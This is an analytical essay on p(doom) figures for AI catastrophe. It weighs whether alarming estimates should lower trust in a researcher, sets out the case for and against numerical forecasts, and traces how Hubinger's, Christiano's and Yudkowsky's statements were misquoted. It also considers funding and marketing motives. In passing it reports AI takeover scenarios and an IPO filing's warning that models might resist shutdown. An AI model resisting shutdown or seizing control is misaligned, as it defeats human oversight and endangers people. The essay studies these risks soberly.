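Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that the cold could make them fail. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management said it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

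Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, since everyone's life may be at stake. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set the warning aside. He accuses *Nature* of reversing this burden in a 2023 editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

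If Price is right, the researcher's reliability matters less than it seems to. Suppose a listener would put the risk at 10 percent if the researcher is reliable and at 1 percent if not. If the listener sees a 2 percent chance that the researcher is unreliable, the overall estimate is 9.8 percent. When that chance rises to 20 percent, as in the worked example, the estimate falls only to 8.2 percent. Any precaution worth taking at 9.8 percent is very probably worth taking at 8.2, so the listener may still have to act on the warning despite trusting the researcher less.

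With a threshold this low, nearly every alarm would qualify. Anyone can claim that a disaster is coming, and if the disaster is big enough, C / L becomes so small that people following the rule would act on almost any probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets the victim's wallet by promising something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once the calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it looks tolerable. We can learn little about how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be. Price admitted in 2015 that he was not sure how to rescue the good ideas from reputation traps without "opening the floodgates".

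He later answers that listeners should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the claimed odds for AI are far from tiny anyway. Neither point helps a listener who doubts a particular researcher's judgement, because that listener also has reason to doubt the researcher's expertise and the odds the researcher claims. The answer works better for a whole field, since hundreds of researchers are unlikely to all be unreliable, although they may share a mistake.

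The builders of the atomic bomb handled a similarly alarming claim well. In 1942 some of them feared that an atomic explosion might set off an unstoppable nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others took the possibility seriously, did the calculations, which took little effort, and found that the air would lose energy too fast for the reaction to continue. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so someone who hears a warning about AI can't wait for one to settle the matter.

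Some responses to a warning about AI also demand far more than others. Hearing a researcher out takes an hour and a research programme costs some millions, but stopping the development of AI could mean great losses for the world. For this reason, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who want p(doom) figures kept out of policy, put the burden of proof on the opposite side from Price. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024, that people who want governments to restrict others' freedom must justify the estimates behind the demand. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different actions. Price has a strong case for listening and investigating, but he would need much better estimates of p and C to justify a ban.

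### The case against the number

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate risks by counting past cases, but forecasters have no suitable set of cases, which statisticians call a reference class, for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

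A forecaster can calculate the risk of a catastrophe from a reliable model of how the world works. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. But an asteroid is a purely physical system, while the risk from AI depends on inventions that nobody has made yet and on what governments and companies do about them.

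That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record might justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, but they argue that no record can show skill at estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. Similarly, having called many elections correctly would not make someone credible when they predict that aliens will land within a year.

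A mathematical argument compares two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so it turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 1 percent risk, exaggerating it by a factor of ten thousand. If the two forecast events across the full range of probabilities, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

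This argument is good against someone who says 1 percent but much weaker against someone who says 50 percent. A forecaster who gives 50 percent to events that happen one time in a hundred will soon stand out, because if the estimate were right, the chance of ten such events in a row not happening would be only about 1 in 1,000. The objection to high estimates therefore depends mostly on the point about aliens and elections, that skill in one subject may not carry over to another.

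Estimates vary as widely as one would expect if the critics are right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38 percent, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and partly because a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment to AI safety. If they are right about the second reason, a high estimate may be evidence of which group the speaker belongs to, but little evidence of the speaker's competence.

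In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so tell us little about the world. She still thinks that the superforecasters are probably closest to the truth. These views are hard to reconcile fully, since someone with no clue about the answer would have no reason to prefer one guess.

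Even a correct number may not help much. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but missed the laptop and the games console because they had not thought about what form computers would take. By the same reasoning, a government that learned p(doom) was exactly 12 percent would still not know what to guard against.

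Other critics argue that a number makes the person giving it seem more expert than they are. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10 percent", most people take this for an expert's estimate, like an epidemiologist's Covid forecast. But epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to go on. Gold, a software engineer, adds that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years' professional experience. In Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall agrees with Gary Marcus that most of the alarmed insiders know very little about the fields they expect extinction to come from.

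The point about youth is weak, because more experience does not seem to produce a better method. Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades, yet he gives about the same figure as Hubinger and calls such figures gut feelings. Marcus's point is stronger, because someone who says that AI will kill everyone with an engineered virus is making a claim about biology as well as computers. Gold is also right that a job title can make a guess sound like a measurement. He still wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong, but without a made-up number.

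A single figure can also mislead people about what the speaker thinks. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, notes that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80 percent. This need not conflict with "above 10 percent" in September, because the earlier figure included disasters short of killing everyone and was not limited to ten years. But someone who had heard only the earlier figure would think he was much more worried than someone who had heard only the later one.

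### The case for giving one

People who defend these estimates accept that nobody has measured the risk, but they deny that a probability has to be a measurement. When a researcher says "10 percent", she may mean only that she is as confident of the catastrophe as she would be of drawing the single red ball from a bag of ten. This is a personal probability, or degree of belief, not a claim about how often such catastrophes happen. On this view, people can put a number on extinction as long as everyone understands that it stands for a level of confidence. A political scientist takes this view in *We're all going to die?*, an essay written after Hubinger's post.

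Gold complains that not everyone understands that these estimates are guesses. But this is a complaint about labelling, and a researcher can address it by adding the words "this is a guess".

Avoiding numbers also causes problems, because people interpret words so differently. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, cites a study in which 23 NATO officers gave widely varying interpretations of expressions of likelihood. It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own in words, such as that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. A reader who commented on their essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that it is small or that restrictions would make it worse.

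Vague words can hide a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Both groups could honestly have called the catastrophe "unlikely", even though their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

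Numbers also let others catch mistakes. The Metaculus employee imagines a sceptic who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million, thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The error is probably a slip, since the post describes the change as tenfold when the figures given differ by a factor of a thousand. Readers could not have found it if the post had only said that the sceptic went from "hardly worried" to "somewhat worried".

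Finally, other people can score a numerical estimate once the outcome is known. Harford writes that Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, found many experts too vague to be held to account. Tetlock's solution was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that this method is not fully satisfactory for forecasts of human extinction.

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check, so forecasters have tried also predicting smaller and nearer harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of disasters of many sizes, including harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If the forecasts of smaller disasters prove accurate, people have some reason to take the forecasts of larger ones seriously.

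In October Harford reported that these AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050. When the dashboard opened in September, the figures for AI were 0.47 percent and 6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute updates the dashboard regularly, which may explain the difference. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The institute's panel of human experts had given 2 percent for a similar question.

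Hubinger's figure is higher than any of these, even the ones for 2050, although he meant the death of all humans and allowed only ten years for it. Forecasters with a proven record on other subjects do not have a good one on AI, which is a reason not to dismiss his figure in favor of theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well overall. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, given before the results were in, to prefer the forecasters' lower figures if one must use any. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all.

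Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it will be, but those who expect powerful AI to arrive late will naturally give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030.

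The two sides disagree less about these smaller questions than about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

### Discounting the figure or the person

The arguments against p(doom) estimates are good reasons to discount the figure. A listener who hears "50 percent" learns that someone who knows the technology is very worried, but should not treat 50 as more accurate than 30 or 20. The size of the number still carries some information, because a researcher who says 50 percent and one who says one in a million hold different beliefs and will probably recommend different policies.

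The same arguments give little reason to trust the person less. If nobody has a reliable method, a researcher who gives a high figure has failed at something everyone else fails at too. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have criticized these estimates as thoroughly as anyone, write in the 2026 preface to their essay in AI as Normal Technology that they do not think forecasters intend to mislead. The worked example justifies some loss of trust, but only to the extent that reliable researchers avoid giving such estimates. The loss should be close to nothing for an estimate of 10 percent and modest for one of 50 percent.

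Extreme confidence is a better reason for distrust than an alarming estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that a risk assessment must allow for the chance that it is wrong. Someone who puts extinction at 99.99 percent leaves almost no room for error in a long argument about technology that does not exist yet. The same is true of a critic who is 99.99 percent sure that extinction will not happen, though listeners seldom consider that critic a crank.

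Listeners can also learn a lot from what the speaker says along with the number. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, recommends examining the path to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the figure. Suppose that, among the 61 researchers who gave a high estimate, 60 percent of the reliable ones also say which event they mean, describe how it could happen and admit that the figure is a guess, while only 20 percent of the unreliable ones do so. The chance that a researcher who does all three is unreliable is then between 7 and 8 percent, down from 20 percent.

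Any remaining distrust should be limited to the researcher's judgment about catastrophe, because someone can judge humanity's chances poorly and still run careful experiments. Colleagues can repeat those experiments, so they don't need to guess from the researcher's p(doom) whether the results are sound.

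## How do estimates change when they are quoted?

Most people see a researcher's estimate second-hand, in a headline or someone else's post. The quoted version may leave out the time span, the exact outcome, a condition or the researcher's uncertainty, any of which could help readers judge the researcher. It may even name the wrong person. Critics can then attack a researcher for a claim that somebody else wrote.

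### Evan Hubinger's sentence

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduces both of Hubinger's posts from September 2026. In the first, after agreeing that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the follow-up he said that "the risk from present models is low". He was therefore giving a personal estimate, with a minimum of 10 percent and no maximum, that AI kills everyone by about September 2036. (Strictly, "it" could mean the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, but reporters have generally taken it to mean that AI does so.)

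Some outlets reported Hubinger's estimate well. The BBC's opening lines, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), gave the right time span and mentioned the risk from current models. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* also explained that the figure was his own, not an official Anthropic estimate.

Other articles changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to 2030 or the end of the decade. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gets both the date and the speaker wrong, although the summary below it has both right. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post accurately but a few lines later describes it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. An Irish Times headline also gave 2030. *L'IA qui dérape et tue tous les humains*, in the French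 edition of Tom's Hardware, makes the error inside the quotation marks, translating Hubinger's words as "d'ici la fin de la décennie" (by the end of the decade). The English edition's article, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, has the correct wording.

The mistake probably comes from Coxon's thread, where he wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger began his reply by saying that Coxon was correct. Axios opened its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans this decade. That summary is defensible, because Hubinger had endorsed Coxon's claim about what could happen, but he gave his number only for the next ten years.

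The change of date matters. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of catastrophe in the 4.3 years between the post and the end of 2030 is

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044

or a little over 4 percent. "10 percent by 2030" more than doubles that. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, and someone who expects AI to start improving itself soon might place much of it before 2031, but his post gives no figure for that period.

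The wrong date could also damage his reputation later. If humanity is still here in January 2031, people who remember "10 percent by 2030" may count it as a failed prophecy, even though his ten years will have more than five left to run. (It would be a poor test in any case, since someone who gives 10 percent expects that the catastrophe will probably not happen.)

Like Chen, the Quebec news agency Agence Science-Presse credited the number to Coxon, who had given no probability. In a rumour-checking column on 25 November, which L'Express reprinted, the agency wrote that he was convinced of a 10 percent chance within ten years. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* confused Coxon and Hubinger in another way, by calling Hubinger a former Anthropic employee.

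Listeners need to know whose estimate it is to judge how much weight to give it. Hubinger leads a team that works on the problem and was still at Anthropic, while Coxon had left after a few months on pretraining. Critics who think these figures are made up can now also accuse Coxon of inventing one.

Some changes made the warning milder. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, although his post is consistent with an estimate as high as 40 percent. The article's summary also added "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger hadn't written. A reader would conclude that 10 percent is his estimate for a world that fails to take precautions, and that his overall estimate is lower. Briefly News described ">10%" as "a precise probability".

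A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that people worried about AI often state only the low end of their range, because it is easier to defend and high enough to justify acting. Readers then remember that number as the speaker's real estimate.

Many reports also left out the follow-up about present models. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted the first post accurately but omitted the second. Briefly News reports that one viewer of a CBS clip about the post commented, "This means it's already out of control." International Business Times included the follow-up but overstated it, reporting that current models pose no extinction threat when the post had called the risk "low."

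The omission affected Newport's argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He wrote that Hubinger was "likely referring" to agents like the ones that carried out the summer's hacking attacks, and argued that the companies could simply stop building such systems. Hubinger wrote in his follow-up that his worry is superintelligence. Newport's title is even further from the original, because it turns one employee's fear of an accident into a threat by his employer. Newport did print Hubinger's first post word for word, so an attentive reader can see the difference.

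### Paul Christiano's several numbers

In a podcast interview in spring 2023, Christiano said there was maybe a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and "overall, maybe" something closer to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) quotes both figures.

Three headlines gave different figures from the same interview with Christiano. Bove's gave the smaller figure, which was a range. Al-Sibai's, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of that range. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity* put 50 percent in its headline and called Christiano one of ChatGPT's creators, though he left OpenAI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

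Christiano saw that people were misinterpreting him and published the longer list that includes his 20 percent for the death of most humans and his 46 percent for a ruined future. He put an AI takeover at 22 percent. The 20 percent was made up of 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46 percent breaks down differently:

46% (ruined future) = 22% (AI takeover) + 9% (most humans die without a takeover) + 15% (other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia)

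The sum leaves out the 11 points for deaths in a takeover because the 22 points for takeover already include them. Nearly half of Christiano's "doom" is therefore a takeover, which some or even most people might survive, and about a third involves neither a takeover nor mass death.

He also warned that the figures had about half a significant digit, and that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only one of the estimates had much to do with his job, a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by humans take over, and he advised against deferring even to that.

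Reporters kept using the podcast figures. In April 2024 the US government made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Ars Technica's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, introduced him as known for predicting a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in "doom", and gave the 10 to 20 percent figure further down. Fudzilla's *US AI Safety Institute hires a doomer to run things* (2024) said he had publicly given a 50 percent chance that AI "will wipe out humanity".

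Christiano did not make the prediction that Fudzilla attributed to him. He put the probability that most people would die, meaning more than half, at 20 percent, and the probability that everyone would die has to be lower than that. Someone who read only Fudzilla might reasonably trust him a little less because of the misattributed prediction.

Leaving out a condition can distort an estimate as much as changing the outcome. In the discussion below his list, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid one, and at 22 percent with realistic efforts. His September 2026 warning of a permanent loss of control, which Axios quoted in full, also begins with a condition, "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". Quoting the warning without that condition would turn it into a prediction that the loss of control will happen.

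Lists of many people's estimates tend to leave out which outcome each person was estimating. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then includes Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent in a table, although his wording also covers disasters that most people survive. A similar list on SSC Podcast (2023) was more careful, giving 50 percent for Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, but noting that he had answered only "a somewhat related question".

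Even an accurately quoted figure can lose the speaker's uncertainty, because people outside the field hear percentages differently. Axios points out that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public's interpretation is reasonable, since Hubinger's job is much closer to a head of safety's than to a commentator's.

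### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

Journalists can also distort what a researcher wants done about the danger. Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe above 95 percent. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in Time magazine in March 2023, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI training chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

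He went further and said diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over "preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Futurism quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes along with his proposal for an agreement. The headline, preserved by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, mentions only the bombing. It fairly describes the most striking part of the article but leaves out that the bombing was a last resort for enforcing a treaty. Someone who saw only the headline might think Yudkowsky was urging people to attack data centres now.

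Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* made a more serious mistake by reporting that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that won't stop their research. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that governments should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre even if it belonged to a nuclear power. He added that if he had wanted anyone to use nuclear weapons first, he would have said so very clearly.

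The article's text supports him on this point. Vice's headline is harder to dismiss, because he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. He believes that advanced AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, while some people would survive a nuclear war. Readers who don't know about that belief, or don't share it, will find the ranking monstrous.

Yudkowsky's clarification does not make his proposal safe, because bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war whatever weapon the attacker used. A commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was alarmed because Yudkowsky wanted governments to commit to military strikes, including against nuclear powers. Critics could object strongly to the proposal without misreading it, but some people continued to remember it as a demand for nuclear strikes. At least one reader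 who had accused him of demanding them withdrew the charge after rereading the article.

### What surveys of researchers show

A survey contains many estimates, so journalists have more ways to misreport it. When AI Impacts published its 2023 results, according to Scientific American, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive. The 5 percent figure was the median rather than a shared estimate, and half of those who answered gave 5 percent or more.

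Readers can learn little from a median of 5 percent about how many people gave at least 10 percent. Suppose 101 researchers answer, of whom 50 say zero and one says 5 percent. The median is 5 percent whether the other 50 all say 6 percent or all say 90 percent, but nobody has given at least 10 percent in the first case, and about half have in the second. In the real survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the wording.

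The best-known version of the claim about half of researchers comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for safer technology. In a widely viewed talk in March 2023, they said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which invited about 4,300 researchers and received 738 replies. Only 162 respondents answered the question about losing control, and their median answer was 10 percent. A correct but much less memorable version would have been that half of 162 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

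Shortening the claim again, to "half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", reverses what many respondents meant. A researcher who answers 10 percent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the catastrophe won't happen.

Critics doubt that the answers represent the whole field, even when they are summarized accurately. In 2023 only about 14 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited took part, so half of the respondents amounts to about 7 percent of those invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer unsolicited requests for more work. She suspects that junior people and those eager to be heard are more likely to reply. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose participants might have worried more about other harms.

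Thomas Dietterich objected to questions that assume superhuman machines will exist, and argued that almost any answer to them could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and the survey did not ask them to justify their predictions.

Katja Grace and her colleagues replied that they had invited more people, from more conferences, than in earlier surveys, partly to answer complaints about the low number of respondents.

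Inviting more people enlarges the sample but doesn't solve the problem Mitchell raised if the same kinds of people keep replying. The criticisms are good reasons not to write "half of AI researchers" without saying how many answered, though they don't show that the true share is lower.

### Stephen Schneider's missing sentence

A quotation about how to discuss a danger can also harm a scientist. In October 1989 the magazine *Discover* quoted the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider describing a "double ethical bind". He said that as a scientist he had to include every doubt and caveat, but he also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. He said scientists therefore "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of doubts. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective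 and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

The following month an editorial in the *Detroit News* quoted the passage without its final sentence, and opponents of climate policy have repeated the shortened version ever since. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the American Physical Society's newsletter, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider denied saying this in a reply in the same newsletter.

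In the full quotation, Schneider describes a conflict between being honest and being effective, and hopes scientists can be both. The shortened version makes him sound as though he is permitting them to mislead the public. The full version still gives some reason for concern, because he says that getting coverage meant offering scary scenarios and playing down doubts, and a reader could fairly wonder how often he had done so.

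## Are researchers who warn of catastrophe after money, attention or power?

Schneider's critics accused him of exaggerating for the sake of the climate. AI researchers who give high estimates are more often accused of exaggerating for their own benefit, though critics disagree about whether that benefit is research grants, sales, favourable laws or fame. Motives can't be observed directly, but these different motives should produce different behaviour, some of which is on record.

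### Grants for alarming research

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some experts on AI risk make their living by predicting doom, and that listeners should discount what they say. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruism, worries more about the movement's influence. She told Scientific American that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting it "set the agenda for the AI industry".

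AI Impacts is a common example. Its funders include Effective Altruism Funds and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Grace admitted that she could do little without denouncing effective altruism to answer the complaint that she and her colleagues are effective altruists, but she said their beliefs are "more all over the place than people think". The money could have influenced which questions AI Impacts asked researchers, but it is much less likely to have influenced the answers, because most of the thousands who replied presumably had nothing to gain from those funders.

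Funders have also paid people who work closer to government. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy supported, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This is good evidence that the funders wanted to influence policy, but it isn't evidence that the fellows said anything they didn't believe.

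Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article, makes this charge about events in September 2026. Those who shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes included Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that helped shape California's AI laws, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, lists 2025 grant recommendations of $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

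If anything, his investment makes the story less suspicious. The groups he funded were spreading an attack on a company he had invested in, shortly before it sold shares to the public. An investor who cared only about profit would have wanted them to keep quiet, unless he thought the alarm would raise the share price.

Moskovitz, the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and one of Anthropic's first investors, is in a similar position. According to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. He says Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

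Grants can distort a field even if every researcher is honest. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers are very worried about AI, and each of the 100 writes one paper a year. If a funder then pays the worried 10 to work on the subject full time and they write five papers each, they produce 50 of the field's 140 papers, or 36 percent, though they are still a tenth of the researchers and nobody has changed their mind. Someone who judged expert opinion by counting papers would greatly overestimate how many researchers are very worried. This is the best version of the funding charge, and it is a reason to rely more on surveys of the whole field than on the volume of published warnings.

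If the cruder version were true, and researchers sounded alarmed in order to get grants, people who don't need grants would be calmer. But those who warn of catastrophe include Hinton, who doesn't need grants, and some staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay far better than nonprofits do. The nonprofits may soon have a financial reason to be polite to Anthropic, too. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, about $112 billion at the offering price, and that charities are already preparing to ask its newly rich employees for donations. Even so, Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that days before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

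### Danger as advertising

A company that warns its technology might end the world also implies that the technology is very powerful, which may attract customers and investors. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that sceptics have long seen AI companies' warnings this way. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reports that Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", as Axios put it.

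The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little to lose, and that doing so set it apart from competitors as the company that cared about safety. Coxon had joined the company because of that reputation. On this account, the warnings help Anthropic recruit and sell whether or not the people giving them are sincere.

The timing of Coxon and Hubinger's posts is less suspicious than it looks. They posted on 8 September, ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but AI researchers and executives had been warning of catastrophe for years, so almost any date for the offering would have followed a warning.

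A better test is whether the warnings helped Anthropic. They probably did not help it raise money in its early years. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture capital firms passed on the company for years, partly because they feared it was too fixated on safety to make money. The September warnings led David Sacks to demand that the share offering stop until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The offering went ahead, but a company is unlikely to plan a marketing campaign that could delay the largest share offering in history. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) also mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Posts in which senior staff say that AI could kill everyone might help the plaintiffs show that the company knew of the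 risk.

On 26 October, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which had gone public in June, devoted 38 pages to risks in its own filing.

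The State of AI treats the filing as a turning point, because a company can be liable for what it tells investors. That liability gives the passage on extinction some weight, but it is still weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk that later materialises and have much less reason to sue over a listed risk that never does, so lawyers tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The filing gives no probability, so a manager who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could approve the same wording as one who put it at 30 percent.

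Anthropic also used AI's dangers to promote its share offering. In a letter to prospective shareholders, its founders wrote that they had set up the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Boston 25 News reports that they presented the offering as a step towards reducing the risks. Critics who call the warnings marketing can fairly cite that letter.

Investors were not put off. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and closed 17.1 percent higher on the first day. In early October, a month after Coxon resigned, prospective buyers still thought the company might be worth $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Neither event had much to do with the risk of extinction.

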